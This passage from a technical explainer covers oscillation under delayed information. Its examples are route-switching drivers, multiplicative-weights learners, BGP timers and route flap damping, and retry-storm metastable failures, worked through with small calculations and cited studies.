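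The condition applies only to corrections that continue between readings. If the operator pumped out 10 centimetres and then switched the pump off, she could take the next reading at any time.

### Drivers who read the same bulletin board

A crowd can behave like the pump even if each member acts only once per report. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) models a network with very many agents, which we can picture as drivers, each responsible for a negligible part of the traffic. Travel times depend on the traffic, and a bulletin board lists them as they were at its last refresh. At random moments, each driver looks at another route and decides whether to switch.

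The simplest rule is always to take the faster route. Fischer and Vöcking show that it leads to oscillation however often the board refreshes. A calculation with two identical routes shows why. Suppose each driver reconsiders r times an hour on average. While the board shows route A as slower, drivers leave it one after another, and after T hours a fraction e^(−rT) of them remains. The board then refreshes and shows route B as slower, so the drivers start to move back. The traffic settles into a cycle in which the busier route starts each interval with a share of

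1/(1 + e^(−rT)).

The table assumes that drivers reconsider once an hour on average.

| Time between refreshes | Split of traffic at each refresh |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 52 to 48 |
| 30 minutes | 62 to 38 |
| 1 hour | 73 to 27 |
| 3 hours | 95 to 5 |

Refreshing the board more often makes the swings smaller but never removes them, because drivers respond as strongly to a one-second advantage as to a one-hour advantage. Taking turns doesn't help either, although it would bring the Cournot firms studied by Liu and colleagues to equilibrium. These drivers already move one at a time, but they all read the same out-of-date board.

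*Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar result for a constant delay, where agents always see the network as it was T hours ago. The busier path's peak share is 1 − 1/(2e^(rT)). With one reconsideration an hour (r = 1) and a one-hour delay (T = 1), that is 82 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an hourly board. The peak is higher with the constant delay because the information is always an hour old, while the board's is half an hour old on average. Longer delays increase both the size and the period of the swings.

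Some delay can remain even when reports are updated continually. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulates a two-lane freeway with a stalled car in one lane and a bypass around it. The travel times shown to drivers update whenever a vehicle completes a route, so there is no refresh interval to shorten. But each travel time reflects conditions during a trip that has already ended, and those conditions will have changed for drivers who set out now. Whenever congestion on the freeway sent drivers to the bypass, the traffic oscillated with a period of about 1,000 seconds. The period depended mainly on how long the jam behind the stalled car took to clear.

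### Switching with a probability tied to the advantage

In Fischer and Vöcking's remedy, drivers switch routes with a probability that rises with the time they would save. A driver who could save ten minutes might switch half the time, and one who could save one minute might switch one time in twenty. Fewer drivers therefore switch as the routes' travel times get closer, just as the pump slows when the surplus is small. Under a rule like this, traffic converges to an equilibrium if the refresh interval is not too long.

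Fischer (2007), in *Dynamic Selfish Routing*, states how long is too long. The rate at which drivers switch must fall in inverse proportion to the steepness of the travel-time functions and to the refresh interval. As a formula, the condition is

α ≤ C/(β · T).

Here α, the switching probability per minute of advantage, measures how eagerly drivers respond. The slope β is the largest amount by which the travel time on any road can rise per unit of added traffic. T is the refresh interval, and C is a constant independent of the other three. If the interval doubles, the largest permitted α halves. A small enough α satisfies the condition for any finite interval. But a single road where travel time rises steeply with traffic raises β and lowers the permitted α for every driver. Travel time tends to rise most steeply when a road is nearly full, which is also when drivers most want to leave it.

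The constant k is easy to find for small deviations from an even split between two identical routes. Suppose each route takes 60 minutes times its share of the traffic, so both take 30 minutes at an even split. If route A has a share ½ + x of the drivers, it takes 120x minutes longer than route B. About half the drivers are on A, so if each reconsiders once an hour, a share of about ½ · α · 120x, or 60αx, leaves every hour. This is the same relationship as in the pump example, with k = 60α.

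A driver with α = 1/60 is certain to switch only to save a full hour. Then k is 1 per hour, and the traffic settles if the board refreshes at least every two hours. With α = 0.1, drivers always switch to save ten minutes, and the board must refresh at least every 20 minutes for the traffic to settle. In general, k = rαβ, so the condition for two routes is rαβT < 2. This calculation holds only near the equilibrium. Fischer's condition covers whole networks, so its constant may have to be stricter.

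Scherrer and colleagues computed the traffic under this rule for three levels of eagerness, with a constant delay of two time units, one reconsideration per unit, and all the traffic on one path at the start. When kT near the equilibrium was 0.2, the traffic approached an even split without overshooting. At 1, it overshot and then settled, and at 2 it kept oscillating. These results agree with the standard threshold for a constant delay, π/2 (about 1.57). That threshold is lower than the board's threshold of 2, again because the information is older.

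### Capping reports and capping decisions

A designer could cap two rates that affect the product rαβT, and the caps have opposite effects. Capping how often each driver may switch lowers r and steadies the loop, but capping how often the board refreshes lengthens T and pushes the loop towards instability.

For example, suppose the drivers with α = 0.1 use a board that refreshes hourly. If each driver reconsiders once an hour, each refresh multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 6 = −5. If each may reconsider only once every four hours on average, the factor is −0.5 and the swings die out. If the designer slows both the board and the drivers so that each driver still reconsiders once per refresh on average, the factor is −5 whatever the interval, and traffic swings just as widely but more slowly, as in the basic growth formula.

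Frequent reports are therefore safe only if drivers switch gradually, and drivers may not want to. Scherrer and colleagues show that an agent can gain by abandoning gradual switching when everyone else keeps to it. This is probably because the others correct an imbalance slowly, so the route that was faster in the old report is usually still faster, and a driver does best by always taking it. The swings return if every driver does this.

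Scherrer and colleagues propose two mechanisms and prove that both make it worthwhile for agents to follow the stable rule. One limits the rate at which traffic may move between paths, which is a rate cap on decisions. The other charges for each switch. Both need a network operator with enough power over the traffic to enforce them.

### Learning agents and the size of the crowd

The drivers described so far follow a fixed switching rule, but many learning programs instead keep a probability for each option and revise it after every round. In a common method called multiplicative weights, the agent multiplies the probability of each route by e^(−ηc), where c is the route's latest cost and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. A costly route loses probability, and it loses more when η is larger.

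If everyone does this at once on two routes, the stability condition takes four steps to derive.

1. Let p be the share of traffic on the first route and p* its share at equilibrium. Let S be the cost slope, the amount by which the cost difference between the routes would change if p went from zero to one. With linear costs, the first route costs S · (p − p*) more than the second.
2. One update multiplies the ratio p/(1 − p) by e^(−ηS(p − p*)). The logarithm of this ratio therefore falls by ηS · (p − p*).
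3. Near the equilibrium, a small change in this logarithm changes p by p*(1 − p*) times as much.
4. A small deviation x therefore becomes (1 − ηS · p*(1 − p*)) · x.

This is the factor 1 − kT once more, and the traffic settles only if

η · S · p*(1 − p*) < 2.

At an even split, p*(1 − p*) is a quarter, so ηS must be below 8. Uneven splits allow slightly larger steps. For example, the limit is about 9.5 if the equilibrium is 70 to 30.

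In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) derive the same threshold and emphasize what it means for large crowds. If each extra driver adds a fixed delay, S is proportional to the number of drivers N, and the limit on the step size is inversely proportional to N. Any fixed step size therefore exceeds the limit once there are enough drivers. Suppose each driver adds 0.001 minutes to the travel time on their route. With 10,000 drivers, S is 20 minutes and the step size must be below 0.4. With 100,000 drivers, it must be below 0.04.

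This holds only if the roads stay the same. If a city doubles its lanes when its drivers double, each driver adds half the delay and the limit does not change. The limit also stays the same if drivers measure delay as a fraction of the worst possible delay, because their steps then shrink automatically as the number of drivers grows.

### Cycles and chaos

Above the threshold, the deviation cannot grow indefinitely, because shares stay between zero and one. Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the equilibrium is an even split, almost every starting point then leads to a two-round cycle. With a step size of 0.3, the threshold in the example is about 13,300 drivers. At 10,000 drivers, each round reverses a small deviation and halves it. At 20,000, traffic ends up alternating between 93 per cent on one route and 93 per cent on the other.

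The average trip then takes 17.4 minutes instead of the 10 minutes at equilibrium. As the number of drivers grows, the average trip time approaches twice the equilibrium time, the worst possible for two equal routes. Yet each route carries exactly half the traffic in the long run, so anyone who checks only these averages will find nothing wrong. A driver who picked one route and never switched would average 10 minutes, 7.4 minutes less than the drivers who learn.

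When the equilibrium is uneven, a large enough crowd makes the traffic chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. For an equilibrium of 70 to 30, Chotibut and colleagues' simulations go from a steady state to cycles of two and then four rounds, and finally to irregular swings. An uncountable set can still be a negligible share of all starting points, so ordinary trajectories may follow a regular cycle despite the proof. For somebody who runs the roads, losing the steady state already causes most of the harm.

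Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found a two-round cycle even with only two agents and two equal routes. The costs lie between zero and one, and the step size η is 10. When both agents start with the same probabilities, S is 1, so ηS is 10, which exceeds the limit of 8.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also found a linear version that converges from any starting point in every congestion game. It multiplies each probability by 1 − εc instead of e^(−ηc), and its step size ε can be any constant that keeps this factor positive. This requirement rules out large steps. In the example with 10,000 drivers, a route can take up to 10 minutes, so ε must be below 0.1, a quarter of the limit for the exponential version. The linear version's safe range is easy to state, but it shrinks as the number of drivers grows.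 With ten times as many drivers, ε must be below 0.01.

### Step sizes that change over time

Drivers can start with large steps and shrink them over time. If the step size in round n is 0.3/√n, the example with 100,000 drivers becomes stable after 57 rounds, but with a million drivers it takes more than 5,600, because the number of rounds needed grows with the square of the number of drivers. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population keeps growing, even slowly, the steps may never become small enough for stability.

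The agents could also adapt their steps to what they observe. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) analyses agents who compare the two routes' average costs over all past rounds, weighted by step size. They take small steps if one route has been clearly better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps if the routes look alike, to find out more. The system still becomes Li-Yorke chaotic when the population is large enough.

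The derivation above helps explain why. In each round, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) falls by the step size times the cost difference, so the sum of these products equals the total fall in the logarithm since the start. The logarithm stays within fixed bounds as the traffic swings, so the sum is bounded too, and its average per round tends to zero. The routes therefore look more and more alike on average while the traffic is still swinging between them, and the agents respond with larger steps.

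The result covers two routes with linear costs and step sizes that stay above a fixed minimum, so it doesn't rule out every kind of adaptation. For example, agents could halve their step size whenever the faster route changes from one round to the next. With 20,000 drivers and an initial step size of 0.3, a single halving would bring the loop below its threshold. But random events also change which route is faster, so agents who follow this rule would eventually take needlessly tiny steps.

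A preprint by Steier (2026), *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games*, gives a more general guarantee. Congestion games have a potential, a single number that falls whenever one agent moves to a faster route. Steier shows that when agents learn by multiplicative weights, this number never rises if the step size is constant and at most 1/L, where L measures how sharply delays can change as agents shift their probabilities of choosing each route. Steier also reports cycles and chaos at large steps.

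For drivers choosing between two routes, 1/L equals 4/S, which is half the stability limit for an even split. At that step size, a small deviation from an even split disappears in one round, and at smaller step sizes the traffic approaches the equilibrium without overshooting. A designer who knows L and stays within Steier's bound therefore has a twofold margin.

### The cost of small steps

Small steps protect against swings but make agents slow to adapt when conditions change. Suppose the designer sets the step size at 0.02, half the limit, for a rush hour with 100,000 drivers. A small deviation then disappears in one round. At night, with 10,000 drivers, the same step size removes only 10 per cent of a deviation per round, so removing 90 per cent takes 22 rounds, or nearly two hours if a round lasts five minutes.

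A reopened road takes even longer to regain traffic under multiplicative weights, because each update multiplies an agent's probability of choosing a route, and that probability is tiny once the agent has almost given up on it. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 drivers still choose a road when it reopens, although it is almost empty and the other takes ten minutes. With a step size of 0.02, the road's share needs about 25 rounds to reach 10 per cent. With a step size of 0.2, which is still safe for 10,000 drivers, it needs three.

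More frequent reports ease this conflict. Since k must stay below 2/T, halving the interval lets agents correct twice as fast just as safely. A better rule for choosing routes also helps. Fischer proves that if agents sample alternative routes in a suitable way, the time to reach an approximate equilibrium depends only logarithmically on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. The main limit is elasticity, the percentage by which travel time rises when traffic rises by one per cent. If a route's travel time in minutes is 1,000 times its share of the traffic, it rises very steeply, but its elasticity is only 1. Fischer also tested a protocol based on these ideas in a detailed simulation of Internet traffic, where it converged quickly and improved throughput.

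### What the models leave out

The models treat traffic as a continuous fluid with constant demand. Real demand changes from hour to hour, and drivers respond to congestion by leaving later or staying home, which reduces the deviation without anyone switching routes. In the learning models, everyone updates at the same moment and knows the latest travel time on every route, including routes they didn't take.

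Agents who know that a report is old can also allow for its age. A driver who expects many others to switch to the faster route may stay on the slower one, which reduces the swing in traffic. But if too many drivers reason this way, the slower route stays crowded.

Habit probably matters more, because many drivers take the same road every day and never look at a report. If only a third of the drivers in the two-route example consult the board, and they are spread evenly over both routes, a third as many switch and k falls by two-thirds. For drivers with α = 0.1, the board then has to refresh only every hour instead of every 20 minutes. A navigation program that persuades everyone to follow the same report removes this protection, and the refresh interval that was safe for a third of the drivers becomes three times too long.

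## Update timers between the Internet's networks

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks. Each learns its routes from its neighbours through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), whereas the drivers in the routing models all read the same report. A network may therefore change its route because a neighbour did, and the neighbour may then change again in response.

Engineers have used three controls on this loop. A timer spaces out each network's messages, a penalty temporarily excludes routes that change too often, and certain rules keep the networks' preferences from conflicting. Only the rules guarantee that the routes settle.

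### Three networks that cannot settle

A network that can reach a block of addresses sends its neighbours an announcement, which lists the networks that traffic will pass through on the way. If it loses the route, it sends a withdrawal. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) describes how a network chooses among the routes its neighbours announce. The network first compares the routes' local preferences, which are numbers its operator assigns and does not pass on to other networks. Path length matters only if the local preferences are equal.

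An operator can prefer a longer route, perhaps because it is cheaper. Griffin and colleagues show that such preferences can conflict in a way that means BGP never settles on a stable set of routes. Their example, BAD GADGET, has four networks and a destination, but three networks are enough to cause the problem.

Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to destination 0. Network 1 prefers the route through 3, network 3 the route through 2, and network 2 the route through 1. Each uses its preferred route only while that neighbour uses its own direct link, because all three reject longer routes. The table starts with network 1 going through 3 and the others using their direct links.

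| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 1 | 3 sees that 2 is direct and switches to it | through 3 | direct | through 2 |
| 2 | 1 can no longer go through 3 | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 3 | 2 sees that 1 is direct and switches to it | direct | through 1 | through 2 |
| 4 | 3 can no longer go through 2 | direct | through 1 | direct |
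| 5 | 1 sees that 3 is direct and switches to it | through 3 | through 1 | direct |
| 6 | 2 can no longer go through 1 | through 3 | direct | direct |

After six changes, the networks are back where they started. A different order of moves would not help, because no combination of routes satisfies all three networks' preferences. If network 1 stays on its direct link, network 2 goes through network 1, so network 3 has to use its direct link, and network 1 then prefers to go through network 3. If network 1 goes through network 3 instead, network 2 has to use its direct link, network 3 then prefers to go through network 2, and network 1 loses its route.

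If there are only two networks and each prefers to go through the other, there are two stable outcomes, since either can use its direct link while the other goes through it. They can still oscillate if they always switch at the same moment, because both leave their direct links, find that neither route works, and return. A small random difference in timing ends the oscillation. Timing can therefore help networks reach a stable outcome only if one exists.

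### What a 30-second timer does

The minimum route advertisement interval, or MRAI, is a rate cap on announcements. After a router announces a route to a neighbour, it must wait before sending that neighbour another announcement about the same destination. The suggested wait in the BGP standard is 30 seconds. If the route changes several times during the wait, the router sends only the latest version.

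Each network changes its route twice in the three-network cycle, so with a 30-second timer the cycle takes at least a minute and each network makes up to 2,880 changes a day. A one-hour timer would lower that limit to 24, but the networks would still never settle on fixed routes.

The oscillation cannot grow either, because each network has only two routes to choose from. The example shows that a rate cap can leave a bounded oscillation running forever. It is not evidence of how a cap would affect a quantity with no upper limit, such as the booksellers' price.

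The timer does limit the number of messages, so it acts directly on a dangerous feedback loop that message volume alone can cause. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes how a router that receives too many updates may fail, and how its failure adds to the load on other routers, which may then fail too. The paper reports that engineers had already observed such oscillations in practice.

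Heitz (2021), an engineer at the router manufacturer Cisco, writes in *A survey on BGP MRAI timer values in practice* that the MRAI timer reduces the multiplication of updates in highly redundant networks. In some routers, however, it takes longer to send a neighbour the complete table of Internet routes because of the timer.

Even without conflicting preferences, a single failure can cause many route changes. A router that loses its best route may switch to one that a neighbour is still announcing, even though that route depended on the same failed link. It may try several outdated routes before it finds one that works, which engineers call path exploration. A timer that is too short lets the router announce many of these outdated routes, while one that is too long delays correct information at every step. Griffin and Premore simulated this trade-off in 2001 and found that the best interval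 depends on the layout of the network, so no single default can be best for every network.

### When some networks use shorter timers

Thirty seconds is a long interruption to a phone call or an online game, so operators have reasons to shorten their timers. They do so one network at a time, and Fabrikant, Syed and Rexford show in *There's something about MRAI* that the resulting mix of timers can increase the number of messages exponentially.

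The simplest example is a chain of stages, each with a straight link and a detour. The end of the chain connects to the destination through a main link and a backup. When the main link fails, the first network in the chain receives an update about the failure but still has an old announcement from the detour of a route over the failed link. It switches to this outdated route and announces it. A moment later it receives an update showing that the route is invalid, but it can't correct its announcement until its timer runs out.

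If the next network's timer is half as long, it can announce two outdated routes while the first network waits, one over its straight link and one over its detour. The third network, whose timer is half as long as the second's, can announce four. In a chain of four stages, the last network goes through nine routes before it settles. Each further stage doubles the number of route changes, which would exceed 500,000 at twenty stages.

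But each doubling requires halving the timer again. If the slowest timer is 30 seconds, the one at the twentieth stage would have to be 57 microseconds, which is far too short to have any effect in a real router. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that the number of updates on any one link grows at most in proportion to the number of networks multiplied by the ratio of the slowest timer to the fastest. They name 5 and 30 seconds as common settings, and mixing the two raises the upper limit sixfold. Some manufacturers set the timer to zero by default, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

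The time in seconds until the routes settle is at most proportional to the number of networks multiplied by the slowest timer. It grows exponentially only if one counts the networks' individual actions or measures time in units of the fastest timer. Operators who shorten their timers may be disappointed, because the worst-case time does not improve until the slowest networks change theirs. Traffic can disappear for the entire time until the routes settle, even if every network still has a working physical connection to the destination.

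Fabrikant and colleagues therefore recommend a new common default instead of leaving each operator to choose. A company that runs several networks can change all its timers on the same day. The researchers also notice that in all their bad examples, the networks farther from the destination have faster timers. They conjecture that the exponential growth would disappear if no network updated faster than those ahead of it on the path.

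### Experiments with real routing software

In *Optimizing MRAI on large scale BGP networks* (2024), Milani, Segata and colleagues tested these predictions by running real BGP software on emulated networks. They built a chain of 17 networks like the one above, changed the route at the end and measured how long the others took to settle. The table gives the average of ten runs for each arrangement.

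| Timers in the chain | Updates sent | Seconds until settled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds everywhere | 88.5 | 156.4 |
| Halved at each stage | 201.3 | 23.0 |
| None | 133.0 | 0.2 |
| Set by position | 64.2 | 16.8 |

The unequal timers produced the most messages, even more than no timer at all, and the number grew exponentially with the length of the chain. But the chain settled almost seven times as fast as it did with 30-second timers everywhere, because halving the timer at each stage makes most of the timers very short and few networks have to wait long. The faster settling is consistent with the theory, which rules out only an improvement in the worst case.

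The last row is Milani and colleagues' own proposal. Timers start close to zero near the origin of the change, reach 15 seconds at the large networks in the middle of the Internet and rise to at most 30 seconds at the far edge. Networks farther from the destination usually wait longer, much as Fabrikant and colleagues suggested. An emulated Internet of 12,000 networks settled in 89 seconds on average with these timers, compared with 220 seconds with the uniform timer, but needed 39 per cent more messages.

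Milani and colleagues did not test the halved timers on the larger network, because the pattern makes sense only along a chain. The exponential growth therefore has experimental support only in a network that Fabrikant and colleagues designed to produce it.

*BGP convergence in an MRAI-free Internet* reports a more reassuring result from a simulation of the whole Internet. Removing the timer from more and more networks improved convergence until only about 10 per cent still used it. Below that level, the number of messages rose sharply when routes disappeared. Timers are very unequal when only some networks use them, yet this mixture worked better than a timer in every network. The worst case may therefore be rare in realistic networks, although a simulation can't rule it out.

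Estimates of which timer settings operators use are mostly guesswork. When a researcher asked about them on a mailing list for network operators in June 2021, one operator replied that more than 99 per cent would be using the manufacturer's default. Another, in *A survey on BGP MRAI timer values in practice*, said they had ignored the questionnaire because they weren't sure what MRAI was, and then could not find the term in two manufacturers' documentation. If most operators never change the setting, a handful of manufacturers in effect decide how unequal the timers are, and an agreement among those manufacturers would bring the timers much closer to equal.

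### A penalty for routes that keep changing

A fixed timer delays every route, including those that rarely change. Villamizar and colleagues explain that the timer would have to last tens of minutes or even hours to stop a route that repeatedly fails and returns, and every ordinary repair would then take as long to spread. They propose route flap damping, a cooldown that applies only to unstable routes and lasts longer the more often a route has changed.

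The router keeps a penalty score for each route. Each withdrawal adds to the score, which halves after a fixed time without changes. When the score exceeds a cutoff, the router stops using the route and announcing it to others. It accepts the route again once the score falls below a lower threshold.

*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the default settings on Cisco routers. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change to a different path adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. The cutoff is 2,000 and the lower threshold is 750. The following run shows a route that fails three times, five minutes apart, and comes back at once each time.

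| Minutes | Event | Score | Router uses the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First failure | 1,000 | Yes, once it returns |
| 5 | Second failure | 1,794 | Yes, once it returns |
| 10 | Third failure | 2,424 | No |
| 25 | No further failures | 1,212 | No |
| 35 | No further failures | 750 | Yes |

If the route kept failing every five minutes, its score would level off at about 4,850 after each failure, and the router would not use it again until 40 minutes after the last failure. A route that fails every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, is never damped, because its score halves before each new failure adds 1,000 points and so never exceeds the cutoff.

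Damping can interrupt the three-network oscillation but not end it permanently. With a 30-second timer, each network receives a changed path from its preferred neighbour every 30 seconds and adds 500 points to that route's score. The fifth change brings the score to about 2,390, so within about two minutes a network stops using the route through its neighbour, and the others can then settle. About 25 minutes later, the score falls below 750 and the router accepts the route again. The oscillation then resumes because the preferences still conflict. The networks would oscillate for a minute or two roughly every half hour, sending far fewer messages but still not reaching a stable outcome.

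### Why damping punished well-connected networks

The score counts messages, and a single failure can produce several through path exploration. Suppose a network has many connections to the Internet and a link fails. A distant router might receive three replacement paths, 30 seconds apart, and then a withdrawal. These add up to about 2,430 points after decay. Even if the link works again a minute later, the distant router ignores the network for about 25 minutes. A network with only one connection would have caused a single withdrawal and 1,000 points, well below the cutoff.

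Redundant connections, which operators buy to make their networks more reliable, could therefore make a network unreachable for longer. Unequal timers increase this risk because they multiply the updates that follow one failure. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can also fake repeated failures so that other networks damp the victim's routes.

Many operators switched damping off, and in 2006 a working group of RIPE, a forum of mainly European network operators, advised others to do the same. In *RFC7196*, Smith (2014) told Australian operators that the new standard by Pelsser and colleagues replaced this advice. The standard keeps the damping algorithm but raises the cutoff to at least 6,000 points, or 12,000 for cautious operators. Pelsser and colleagues based these numbers on a week of routing data from autumn 2010, in which 3 per cent of address blocks caused 36 per cent of the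 messages at one router.

| Cutoff | Share of address blocks damped | Updates compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 89% |

Raising the cutoff from 2,000 to 6,000 spares nine out of ten of the damped address blocks and keeps about 40 per cent of the saving in messages. That seems worthwhile, since an unreachable network is usually a bigger problem than some extra messages. However, even more slow instability goes undamped. A route can fail every four minutes, or 360 times a day, without reaching the higher cutoff.

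Damping may never start if an operator chooses the cautious cutoff of 12,000 points and leaves the other settings at their defaults. By default, a Cisco router excludes a route for at most 60 minutes after its last change, which limits the score to 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000 points.

Pelsser and colleagues also advise manufacturers to keep the old defaults to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who turns on damping without reading the standard may therefore still get the cutoff of 2,000. The data are now 16 years old and don't show what share of operators use damping today or which settings they use.

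### Preferences that cannot conflict

The oscillation ends for good only if the networks' preferences have a stable outcome. Griffin and colleagues show that BGP always settles on the same outcome if the preferences contain no "dispute wheel". This is a ring of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to a route of its own.

This condition is hard to check directly. Operators keep their preferences private, and even with full information, deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large network. A conflict can also stay hidden for a long time. In another of Griffin and colleagues' examples, the networks settle normally until one link fails, and the remaining links then form BAD GADGET.

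Rules named after the computer scientists Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford avoid the need for such a check. They rely on the business relationships between networks. In most cases a customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while networks of similar standing often exchange traffic without payment, as peers. The rules require three things:

- A network prefers routes through its customers to routes through peers or providers.
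- It announces customer routes to everyone, but routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
- No network is its own provider, even through a chain of other networks.

Suppose destination 0 is a customer of all three networks in the example. Network 1 may then prefer the route through 3 to its direct link only if 3 is also its customer. The conflict can persist only if 3 is a customer of 1, 2 is a customer of 3, and 1 is a customer of 2. That would make each network an indirect customer of itself, which the rules forbid, so at least one network must prefer its direct link. If this is network 1, then 2 goes through 1, 3 uses its direct link, and no network has a better route available. These routes stay in place whatever the timers are, and a failed link can't restart the conflict because the rules still hold for the remaining links.

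The networks also have a financial reason to follow these rules, since they earn money on traffic they send to customers. By contrast, drivers are stabilized by a rule of gradual switching, but each driver can gain by breaking it. Fabrikant and colleagues think business and performance goals are the most likely reason lasting oscillations between networks are rare in practice.

### Conflicts inside one network

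Persistent oscillation has also appeared inside individual networks, where routers belong to the same operator but do not all have the same information. In large networks, some routers collect routes from a group of other routers and pass on only the best one. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) works through an example with two such routers, here called West and East. West collects routes A and B, and East collects route C.

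| Route | Neighbouring network | Neighbour's ranking | Cost from West | Cost from East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 13 | 12 |

The neighbour ranks its links by where it would rather receive traffic, and a lower number is better. A router may compare these numbers only between routes from the same neighbour. It therefore discards B if it knows about C, then picks the shortest remaining route.

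1. West knows only A and B. It picks B, which is cheaper, and announces it to East.
2. East compares B with C. It picks C because of the better ranking and announces it to West.
3. West discards B because of C. It picks A, which is cheaper than C, and announces it to East.
4. East also finds A cheaper than C. It switches to A and withdraws C, so West again knows only A and B.

In a variant with a different internal structure, one router detects its better route only when it periodically checks its table. Like the timer between networks, the interval between checks sets the pace of the oscillation but does not stop it.

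*Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation* (Walton, Retana and colleagues, 2016) describes how to remove the cause by letting such routers announce more than their best route. If West always announces A and B, and East always announces C, both know all three routes. Both discard B because of C and pick A, which has a lower routing metric than C from either side. Each router's announcements no longer depend on the other's, which removes the feedback loop. Banning the booksellers from using rivals' prices would have broken their loop in the same way, but this fix gives the routers more information instead of less.

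The extra announcements take up memory and can slow convergence, so Walton and colleagues recommend them only for address blocks whose routes oscillate. They also define a smaller set, the best route from each neighbouring network, which is enough to stop the oscillation if links within a group of routers have much lower routing metrics than links between groups.

Sometimes changing a link's cost is enough to stop the routers from switching routes. If the link between West and East cost 100 instead of 1, route A would cost East 105, so East would stay with C at 12 and keep announcing it. West would then stay with A. The two routers would use different routes, and neither would switch.

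## Retry storms and agents that answer each other's messages

A timer between BGP messages slowed the oscillation of the three networks but did not end it. A rate cap does more when the number of messages is what's growing, because it limits how many are sent per hour. But the loop may keep running at that limit.

The gain of such a loop is the average number of new messages that one message causes. At a gain of 0.5, one message leads to a total of two, including itself, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. If every message causes exactly one more, the exchange never ends, and if every message causes two, the number of new messages doubles each round.

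### Overload that outlasts its cause

A program that gets no answer from a server usually sends its request again. If each attempt independently has a one in a hundred chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only one time in a million. But failures caused by an overloaded server are not independent, and each retry adds to the overload.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of a retry storm. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machine then reduces the server's capacity to 600. Requests begin to fail, and the retries double the load to 1,400. When the other program stops, the capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

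In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for breakdowns of this kind, in which a loop keeps a system overloaded after the trigger has gone. They note that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineering and operations research have long dealt with similar problems.

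The overload lasts only if failed requests also use up capacity, for example because the server works on a request until the sender gives up. If the server could reject excess requests without using any capacity, it would still complete 1,000 a second. Only 700 new ones arrive each second, so the backlog of retries would shrink by 300 a second.

Suppose a failed request takes half as much work as a successful one, and the sender retries every failure one second later. At 1,400 requests a second, the server completes 600 and fails 800. The table shows the load after capacity returns to 1,000.

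| Load when capacity returns | 1 second later | 2 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 700 |
| 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 2,100 |

An extra request in an overloaded second causes two more failures, its own and that of a request it displaces, so the gain is 2. Below 1,000 requests a second, nothing fails and the gain is zero. A server can therefore run well for months and then, with the same programs sending it requests, fail to recover from a disturbance of a few seconds. In this example, the server recovers if the load is below 1,300 requests a second when the disturbance ends, but not if the load is above that.

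### How often it happens and how little it takes

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers usually had to reduce the load to end them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and many reports lack detail, so these figures are weak evidence about milder cases.

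In an experiment, the researchers sent a steady stream of write operations to a database that kept three copies of its data. If an operation got no answer within three seconds, the sender retried it up to four times. The researchers then briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
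| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the senders made about 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 operations succeeded. The paper presents one run for each setting, so the boundary between nine and ten seconds may be less sharp than it looks. Still, a ten-second disturbance left the database overloaded for the rest of a 500-second run.

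The senders already had a limit of five attempts per operation. This capped the load at 31,000 attempts a second, but the database collapsed at a load well below that.

Engineers who overlook the loop can strengthen it while trying to repair the system. During an outage at AWS in 2014, storage servers retried an overloaded locking service several times and then took themselves out of use. The engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too early and made them keep going. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make the overload much worse. After a retry storm at the music service Spotify, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand the problem, but in a later incident the logging added work to each retry.

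### The AWS outage of October 2025

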